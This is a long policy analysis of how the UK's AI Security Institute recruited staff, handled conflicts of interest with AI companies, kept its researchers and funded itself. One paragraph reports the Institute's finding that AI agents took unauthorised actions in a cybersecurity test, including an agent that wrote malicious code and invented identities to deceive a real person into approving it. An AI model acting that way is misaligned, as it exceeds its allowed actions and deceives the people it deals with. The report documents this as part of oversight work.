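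Some of the people involved in the Frontier AI Taskforce were already connected through funders and research centres. The Citizens listed about $2.3 million in grants to Krueger from funders connected with effective altruism. Paul Christiano, a Taskforce adviser, had been a technical adviser to one of those funders, Open Philanthropy, and had co-founded the research centre behind ARC Evals. The Taskforce named five organisations where its first researchers had worked, and three of them, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI, specialise in making advanced AI safe. Krueger had studied under Yoshua Bengio, another Taskforce adviser, at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. Rajkumar had also been a researcher there, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

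News of the jobs spread through the same circles. When Hogarth became chair, he publicly invited AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. The same day, ojorgensen (2023) shared his appeal in *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader hoped that suitably qualified members would apply. Someone else with no connection to the Taskforce posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, noting that Hogarth seemed to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. The Taskforce also recruited outside these forums. Anyone could fill in its online form, and by October it was advertising engineering jobs on LinkedIn.

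The investigation was weaker as evidence about hiring. It profiled four people, and three (Christiano, Bengio and the investor Matt Clifford) sat on the advisory board rather than the research team. The board's other four members were three national security officials and a doctor. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an article based on the investigation, claimed that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million, but research grants to academics usually pay for staff, students and equipment. Neither publication identified a qualified candidate the Taskforce had rejected for their views.

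In the Taskforce's defence, it was hiring people to test AI models for catastrophic risks. Few people had done this in 2023, and many who had were already part of this community. But the appeal to mission probably narrowed the pool of candidates further, because a researcher who thinks these risks are exaggerated has little reason to take a pay cut to study them. The talent allowance may therefore have helped to broaden the team as well as enlarge it, by making the job affordable for people who found the work interesting but did not see it as a calling.

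People who share assumptions may overlook the same problems. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving criticised AI companies' safety teams for choosing from a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink. Hiring from those teams could bring the same habits into the Institute, which is a good reason to include people who disagree about which risks matter most.

DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked for comment. Hogarth announced Chowdhury's recruitment on the day the article appeared. This would have been a good answer to the criticism, but she did not stay. Summerfield's appointment gave the Institute another senior researcher on AI's effects on society, and the Institute later studied whether chatbots could change people's political opinions.

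The staff now appear to have more varied professional backgrounds. In 2026 The New York Times reported that they came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder and former government adviser, although he also helped set up the Institute (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The Institute does not appear to publish a breakdown of its researchers' previous employers, so it is hard to tell whether the research teams have changed as much as the leadership.

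In 2025 the Institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from the harms it studies. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics of the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Researchers who specialise in those harms now have less reason to apply.

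## Conflicts of interest when staff come from AI companies

The Institute tests models made by companies that used to employ some of its staff and may want to hire others when their contracts end. A tester who reports a serious flaw could therefore lower the value of shares they still own, or annoy a future employer.

Shares are the simplest conflict to resolve, because the owner can sell them or stay out of work that affects the company. Someone who keeps a second job, perhaps at a university or an investment firm, can withdraw from particular decisions (recusal), but still has two employers with different interests. A job that someone hopes to get is harder to regulate, because they have nothing to sell and may have nothing to declare until they apply.

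The Frontier AI Taskforce promised to follow DSIT's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after government. It did not describe the conflicts policy or mention any extra safeguard for people testing a former employer's models. The government published stricter terms for the chair, Ian Hogarth, but does not appear to have published any for the researchers.

### Hogarth's investments

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the image-model developer Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his stakes in all of these except Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT had judged it out of scope.

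He sold the shares at their June 2023 prices, from when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth at the time of the sale. He therefore could not profit if the Taskforce's work raised their value, although the fixed price would also have protected him if they had fallen. He kept his shareholding in Stability AI but made arrangements to receive no personal gain from it. DSIT does not explain those arrangements or why he did not sell.

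Hogarth also remained a general partner at Plural, his venture capital fund. He agreed not to share non-public information from his government role with outside interests, and to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. When it appointed him, the UK government promised that these protections would apply from the start, with regular checks as the Taskforce's work developed.

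These terms went well beyond declaring an interest and withdrawing from related decisions, but outsiders cannot check all of them. DSIT did not publish the size of the stakes, the buyers or the dates of sale. It also did not name the other investments it judged irrelevant to the Institute, so outsiders cannot tell whether it judged them correctly. The Citizens complained in October 2023 that the people in charge of AI policy were "so cosy with Big Tech". The sales resolved that concern for Hogarth's own financial interests, but could not change his friendships or his outlook.

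Matt Clifford, an investor on the Institute's advisory board, accepted similar but looser terms for his government work. The terms, published by the UK government, required him to make reasonable efforts to sell his stake in Faculty and stay out of all public procurement decisions. DSIT's permanent secretary could decide whether he kept any gain made since his appointment.

Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* criticised gaps in Clifford's disclosures. Democracy for Sale understood that DSIT had withheld details of investments by Entrepreneur First, the company he co-founded, because they were commercially sensitive. In a statement that appears in one of its freedom of information releases, DSIT maintained that he had declared all relevant conflicts to its permanent secretary. A private declaration lets the permanent secretary manage a conflict but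 prevents anyone else from judging how well it was managed.

### What is known about the researchers

DSIT publishes the interests of people on its boards and committees and of those whom ministers appoint directly. Ordinary research staff are in neither group. DSIT also does not appear to have published declarations by senior researchers who came from AI companies, such as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving. They may well have declared their interests privately, but the public cannot tell whether anyone testing OpenAI's models still owns a share of OpenAI or, if so, what DSIT asked them to do about it.

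Researchers who still hold shares in a private company may be unable to sell them, because the company can refuse to allow it. Google's shares trade on a stock exchange, so a former DeepMind researcher could sell theirs far more easily. If a researcher cannot sell, DSIT could ask them to give up any later gain, as Hogarth did, or exclude them from tests of that company's models. Excluding them from those tests would deprive the Institute of their knowledge of how the company builds and protects its models, which may be why the Institute hired them.

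Second jobs are less of a worry when the other employer is a university. The research director Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford, which does not sell frontier models. Universities can still depend on AI companies, though. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, and that this shapes the questions they ask. A secondment from an AI company would create a much more serious conflict, because the tester would still be the company's employee. None of the Institute's published appointments is such a secondment.

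### The rules on leaving

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to stop officials from favouring a company that might hire them, and to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring officials. They cover people on fixed-term contracts as well as permanent staff. They apply for two years after someone leaves the senior civil service, and normally for one year after someone leaves a lower grade. A department can extend the one year to two for a particular role in exceptional cases, but DSIT does not appear to have announced doing so for the Institute.

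Staff below the top grades need permission to take a new job only if they meet one of seven conditions. At least two would apply to many testers. One is having had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service, a period that covers the whole of a two-year contract at the Institute. The other is having had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors.

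Suppose Anthropic offers a job to an engineer at the Institute who has seen confidential details of unreleased models from Google and OpenAI. The engineer has to apply to their department before accepting. The department could approve the move without conditions, make them wait, ban them from lobbying the government or keep them off certain work at Anthropic. It would have to tell Anthropic about any conditions, which could last no more than two years from the engineer's last day of paid service. If no condition could deal with the risk, the department should advise that the job is unsuitable, under the Cabinet Office's guidance.

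Under that guidance, returning to a former profession also counts in the applicant's favour. Someone who came to the Institute from an AI company may therefore find it easier to join one afterwards than a career civil servant would. This is reasonable for the skills and contacts they already had, but much less so for what they learned in government about a competitor's unreleased model.

The Institute's researchers may also count as junior under the rules when they leave, even though high pay put some of their appointments in the same category as a director's. The length of the restrictions depends on whether someone held a senior civil service or "equivalent" post, and the Institute's technical staff have mostly held lower grades. Unless the department decides that a £135,000 salary makes an engineer's post equivalent, the engineer faces one year of restrictions, and the decision on their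 next job stays private.

The most obvious gap in the rules is that staff need approval before accepting a job elsewhere, but not before applying or interviewing for one. A tester could be negotiating with a company while assessing its models, unless DSIT's own conflicts policy requires them to report it. Short contracts make this more likely, because most people on a two-year appointment will have to look for their next job during the second year.

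### Who has moved to AI companies

DSIT publishes its decisions only for directors, deputy directors and their equivalents. It listed two departures for January 2023 to September 2024 and six for 2025. DSIT (2026) lists four more for January to March 2026. None of the 12 entries mentions the Institute, but this is weak evidence about its researchers, since most of them would not be senior enough to appear.

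Three of the 12 were AI officials who went to companies in the industry. One of them joined Nscale, which builds data centres for AI.

| Former DSIT post | New employer | Left DSIT | Started | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic, external affairs | 28 February 2025 | 18 March 2025 | No contact with government for three months; limits on lobbying for a year |
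| Director, AI opportunities and policy | Nscale, chief strategy officer | 1 June 2025 | Not confirmed | No lobbying for a year |
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic, technical staff | 1 December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | No waiting period or lobbying ban |

DSIT told all three not to use privileged information from government, and to stay out of commercial discussions involving their new employer until they left. Despite the limits on lobbying, the deputy director, Daisy McGregor, could still work on the government's new agreement with Anthropic. Ministers had announced that agreement and the Institute's new name together two weeks before she left, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

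DSIT restricted the two policy officials far more than the engineer, James Lowe, who started at Anthropic the day after he left. This fits rules aimed mostly at preventing lobbying. With a researcher from the Institute, the larger risk would be that they use what they know about rival models. The ban on using privileged information is hard to enforce, because if a researcher suggests a better way to train a model, their new colleagues may not be able to tell whether the idea came from a competitor.

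The public moves by people close to the Institute involve politics and advice rather than testing. ACOBA, the committee that then advised on such moves, considered an external affairs job at Anthropic for Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, in its *Advice Letter* (2025). Its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) covered a paid advisory post there for Sunak himself, who had set up the Taskforce as Prime Minister.

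Clifford's move to Anthropic in 2026 caused more trouble, because he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to solve. Three days later Clifford announced that he would resign from ARIA, though he agreed to stay until 6 November (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The dispute was about ARIA, but Onwurah's question applies equally to an Institute tester with a large holding in the company being tested.

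### Whether the ties soften the testing

Even if everyone follows the rules, testers may go easy on companies whose staff they know and whose assumptions they share. Ministers encouraged government and company staff to mix. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, described an exchange programme to send civil servants into industry. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits the Institute's hiring from DeepMind and other companies with building trust between the Institute and those companies. That trust gets the Institute better access, but it could also make its staff reluctant to embarrass people they rely on.

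The Institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. Parliament's human rights committee also criticised this weakness, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the Institute test it first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until American authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October the Institute had regained access to major American models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

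The evidence suggests that the refusal over Mythos 5.1 was not retaliation, although it came only weeks after the Institute had published embarrassing results about an earlier Anthropic model. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States, and the later request reportedly came from the American government. But the episode showed how quickly the Institute can lose access, and staff who know that may soften a report without being asked.

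Defenders of the Institute reply that few other people could do the work. Hatheway, writing about the United States, says most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A government that refused to hire these researchers would have to rely on the companies' own tests or spend several years training its own experts. But company experience is not enough to test for some national security risks, as Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023. That is a good reason to pair former company researchers with intelligence and weapons specialists, who are less likely to have worked for an AI company.

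Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, argues that the Institute "lacks commercial conflicts of interest". This is true of the organisation, which sells no models, but its employees could still own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them later. The column also describes staff who privately worry about new AI systems and want governments to intervene more, which would be surprising if they were trying to please the companies. It says they have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, so they could not easily tell the public if a company had influenced a result.

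The Institute has published findings unfavourable to AI companies. The New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In August 2026 the Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, 17 by an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one built on an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. According to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, the Institute did not say whose model had done this, and Anthropic confirmed that it was its own. The Institute was willing to criticise both companies by name, but it left out the detail most damaging to one of them. It may have had a good reason, such as protecting the person the agent tried to deceive.

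These publications make it unlikely that the companies control what the Institute says. They are weaker evidence against subtler pressure, because outsiders cannot compare them with the results the Institute kept private. It would help to know how many tests the Institute ran on each company's models, how many results it published and what changes the companies requested before publication. If it published good and bad results at about the same rate, the worry about access would be much less convincing.

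The Institute could test the worry about careers by having people with no ties to a company repeat some of the tests run by that company's former employees. If both groups found similar flaws, past employment would probably not be biasing the results. The government could also publish each year, without naming anyone, how many researchers left for AI companies, what conditions it imposed on them, and how many had tested their new employer's models.

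In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for statutory powers to examine models and a regulator separate from the Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. With such powers, the government would no longer risk losing access to models because of a critical report. The powers would do less about conflicts that arise when staff move between AI companies and government, since the new regulator would need many of the same experts.

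## Whether the recruits stayed and the team grew

The Institute's technical team grew from one researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 people in 2026. The government has publicised that growth but has said very little about how many recruits left. Three of the four people who led the Institute's research in May 2024 have since left those posts. Two-year terms that began before the end of 2024 end by December 2026.

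### From one researcher to more than 100

The main headcount figures all come from the Institute, its chair or its department. The latest are from July 2026, when DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the Institute had over 100 technical staff. The AI Security Institute gave the same figure on its home page that month.

| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in the whole of DSIT | AI Security Institute |
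| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers who had started | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers who had started | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | DSIT |

The label changed from "technical researchers" in 2024 to "technical staff" in 2026, and neither has a published definition. A software engineer or an information security specialist is technical staff but may not be a researcher. These two roles made up five of the 15 Institute posts on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list of exceptions. If they made up the same share of the whole team, and the 2024 counts left them out, the 2026 number comparable with 2024 would be closer to 70 than 100. The 2024 counts may have included some engineers, which would make the difference smaller.

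The New York Times reported a lower total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The Institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff should be well above its technical headcount. The newspaper may have been repeating the technical headcount.

In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of "a team of 50-60 by the end of the year". It is unclear whether the Institute met it, because there seems to be no published headcount for December 2024. The team grew by about two people a month between February and May. It had to add nearly three a month to reach 50 by the end of December, and four a month to reach 60.

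Later figures suggest that the Institute probably got near the bottom of its target range by the end of 2024, but there is no good evidence that it reached the top. If the team grew steadily from 30 people in May 2024 to 100 at some point between March and July 2026, it would have had 50 to 53 at the end of 2024. Hiring was probably not that steady. DSIT made 16 appointments without open competition in July and August 2024, many of them technical staff for the Institute, so the team may have grown faster than average that summer.

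### When the first contracts ran out

An appointment made by exception usually lasts up to two years, a limit Gould repeated to Parliament in February 2025. After that, the person has to win an open competition, get an extension or leave.

A researcher with no promise of another contract has to start looking for work during the second year, well before reaching the limit, and may avoid starting a project they couldn't finish in the time left. The Institute can't promise them a permanent job, because someone else might win the open competition for it. It also has to start that competition early, since the average civil service competition took 100 days in the National Audit Office's figures. If a contract ends in July, the Institute has to advertise the job by about March.

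For people on two-year terms, the dates are easy to work out:

- The first recruits of July 2023 reached the limit in July 2025.
- All 23 researchers in post on 5 February 2024 had reached it by 5 February 2026.
- The group of over 30 in post in May 2024 had reached it by May 2026.
- People appointed in July and August 2024 reached it in the same months of 2026.

These dates don't apply to everyone. Some early recruits were on secondment or kept a university job, and the government has not said what contracts the rest had in 2023. A few may have had permanent posts from the start.

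There is very little evidence on whether the recruits stayed. No parliamentary answer or freedom of information release appears to give the Institute's turnover, or the number of people who stayed beyond two years. The performance report in DSIT's accounts gives the Institute's headcount, but not how many people joined or left during the year. The department's ten principal risks in March 2026 included a shortage of digital skills, but none mentioned keeping staff at the Institute. This is only weak evidence against a retention problem, because a team of 100 could have a serious one without it ranking among the department's ten biggest risks.

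The growth in headcount doesn't show that people stayed either. The team grew by about 70 between May 2024 and July 2026. If nobody left, the Institute had to hire about 70 people, or 2.7 a month. If all 30 of the May 2024 staff left and the Institute replaced them, it had to hire about 100, or 3.8 a month. An organisation with its own recruiters and a budget of tens of millions of pounds could plausibly hire at either rate.

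The limit did not force everyone out. Jade Leung joined the Institute in October 2023 and stayed in a full-time role until the end of September 2026, almost three years. If she began on a two-year exception, she must have had an extension or a second appointment, but she may have had a different kind of contract from the beginning. She was one of the most senior people there, so her case is weak evidence of how easily an engineer could stay.

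In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), who was then running the Institute, described a team from around the world with direct experience of the frontier of AI. The earliest two-year terms had already begun to end, so his description suggests that the Institute had kept or replaced much of its expertise, but a director is unlikely to dwell on departures in an end-of-year message.

Researchers may leave over pay, but also for reasons that a higher allowance would not fix. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and that security clearance can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. The article does not establish that anyone left for these reasons.

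The 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list will provide a better test of whether recruits stay. Their 24-month terms all end in 2027. The Commission has published their names, so outsiders should be able to find out how many are still at the Institute a year later, even if the government publishes nothing more.

### Changes at the top

Oliver Ilott, the Institute's founding director, was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Beaumont said he wanted the Institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security".

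According to the AI Security Institute, Beaumont was still interim director in June 2026, but Henry de Zoete had the job by early September. The change seems to have no public explanation except that Beaumont's post was always interim. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

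The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced that Leung would split her time between Downing Street and the Institute, where she remained chief technology officer. After she had done both jobs for more than a year, the Cabinet Office announced in September 2026 that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She continued to advise the Institute as its vice-chair, became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

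Geoffrey Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026, a month after he wrote about his coming departure. By November, the AI Security Institute's careers page listed him as "Former Chief Scientist" and Yarin Gal as "Former Research Director", without giving a date or reason for either change. Irving left a little over two years after he started in April 2024, but that does not show that a fixed term ended his employment. He may have had a different contract or decided to leave anyway.

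In May 2024 the AI Security Institute named Irving, Gal, Leung and Chris Summerfield as its research leadership. By November 2026 all but Summerfield had publicly left the posts they held then, and he was last confirmed as a research director in June 2026. Ian Hogarth was also still chair that June, three years after his appointment.

Hogarth had used these four names to attract applicants, and the careers page still quotes Irving and Gal praising the Institute, although both have left the jobs they held there. If some candidates joined mainly to work with a particular scientist, the Institute will now have to offer people like them other reasons to join. It isn't unusual for senior people to move on after two or three years, and none of these departures shows that the Institute is a bad place to work.

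It is too early to tell whether recruitment has suffered. The AI Security Institute's careers page listed no research vacancies in November, only a job for an engineer to look after workplace technology. The Institute might have filled its posts, paused hiring or been between campaigns.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the Institute had left a July request unconfirmed for almost two months. The Institute then offered a date during a recess, when the MPs would be away. The delay came in the same months as the change of director and the break-up of DSIT, but Byrne does not give a cause. Parliamentary committees are among the few bodies that could press the Institute for its turnover figures, so delays like this also make retention harder to scrutinise.

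### How much money the Institute has

The best-known figure for the Institute's budget is £240 million, which appears in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* and in DSIT's accounts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in June 2025 as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. In the accounts, it is part of DSIT's research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year.

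Mint reports that the AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures probably describe much the same funding, one as a total and the other as a yearly rate, so adding them together would probably count the same money twice. The Institute's website also gives £66 million as its funding per financial year, which makes the figure official, although a website is weaker evidence than audited accounts. The two figures don't quite match, since four years at £66 million would come to £264 million. The extra may come from outside the research budget, or the £66 million may describe a year before the new settlement began.

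The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million in May 2026. This equals the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million that ministers added five months later, but the match is a coincidence because the newspaper published its figure before the £120 million was added. Its total must include other money, perhaps funding from earlier years.

The government announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in that month's Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither report gives the number of years the funding covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, the money would add £40 million a year and bring the annual average to about £100 million.

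Pay for technical staff uses only a small part of the Institute's £66 million budget. If the Institute had 100 of them on £105,000 each, the bottom of its middle pay level, their pay would come to £10.5 million a year, or about £12.3 million with employer pension contributions. That is less than a fifth of the budget. The rest has to cover computing, grants to outside researchers and all the other staff, but the Institute could probably still afford to employ more researchers than it does. A shortage of suitable people, or the government's limits on pay, may hold it back more than its total budget does.

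The £120 million from the Budget will not by itself bring in more senior researchers. The Institute could use it to create posts, but raising the pay for each post would still need permission under the civil service pay rules. The same Budget also gave money to bodies that may want to hire the same people, including £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

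### What the hiring rules can take credit for

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the Institute has been highly effective, partly because it brought leading technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay. They base the claim about talent and salaries on the Civil Service Commission's article about its own work with the Institute, so they add no independent evidence about recruitment.

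A better test is whether the team grew faster after the Commission began approving groups of posts in advance. The Institute asked for help in 2024, and 23 researchers had already started by 5 February that year, so it must have recruited nearly all of them before these approvals began. The table shows "over 30" and "over 100" as 30 and 100.

| Period | Net growth | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
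| June 2023 to February 2024 | 22 | 2.9 |
| February to May 2024 | 7 | 2.0 |
| May 2024 to between March and July 2026 | 70 | 2.7 to 3.1 |

The team grew about as fast before class approvals as it did afterwards. This is surprising, because the regulator presents class approvals as a solution to slow hiring, but it doesn't prove that they made no difference. A larger organisation has more leavers to replace, so the Institute may have been hiring much faster in the later period just to grow at the same rate. It had also probably already approached the people who were easiest to persuade. Growth might therefore have slowed sharply without class approvals. However, the change from counting researchers to counting technical staff may make the later growth look faster than it was.

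The figures show that the Institute could build its first team without a class approval. In 2023 it had a deadline, a small number of posts and a Prime Minister who wanted the work done. Those conditions help to explain why 23 people joined in under eight months, and another department could not reproduce those conditions by copying the hiring rules. Hogarth hinted at the obstacles when he left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

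The £240 million is also a poor explanation for most of the growth. It covers the years from April 2026, but DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in its report on the year that ended in March 2026, so the Institute must have paid most of them from earlier budgets. The promise of four more years of funding may still have helped after it became public in June 2025, because candidates could expect the Institute to outlast their contracts.

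Political support for the Institute has continued through changes of government. The Institute began under a Conservative Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and kept growing after Labour won the 2024 election. Andy Burnham, who took office in 2026, now chairs a Cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries. This support probably mattered to recruits, since few people would take a pay cut to join a body that the next minister might close. Its effect is hard to separate from that of funding, because governments tend to fund the organisations they support.

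A comparison with the Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, supports the claim that money and political backing matter, but it can't isolate the effect of hiring rules. The New York Times reported that the Center would receive about $10 million in 2026. The Institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, nearly nine times as much. On its budget, the Center could not have hired a similar team at similar pay, however flexible its recruitment rules were. It has also changed its name since 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute, and has worked under two administrations with different views on AI.

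Other British bodies would make a fairer comparison, because they have the same employment law and similar pay controls. The Civil Service Commission has extended class approvals to several of them, but it has not published how quickly they hired before and after the approvals. The bodies on its 2025 list were also borrowing staff through secondments, which is different from persuading people to resign from AI companies.

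On this evidence, class approvals probably helped the Institute keep growing but did not get it started. Owen, now the Commission's chief executive, has named AI as a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit", which is a reasonable argument for giving the Institute some freedom. But in August 2026 the Institute advertised for team leaders on £125,000 to £135,000 through ordinary open competition. If it filled those jobs with people as good as those it appointed by exception, the case for continuing the exceptions would be weaker. The pay may have mattered more than the recruitment route, and the Institute can offer the same pay through either.

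The Institute's workload is now also growing. 10 Downing Street wants it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and to help companies with independent evaluation of their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the Institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They suggest that the Institute do less testing before release and more to support British testing firms and research on new threats. That might be sensible, but early access to unreleased models is one of the few things the Institute can offer researchers that most employers outside the AI companies cannot. Less pre-release testing could make it harder to keep the people who came for that access.
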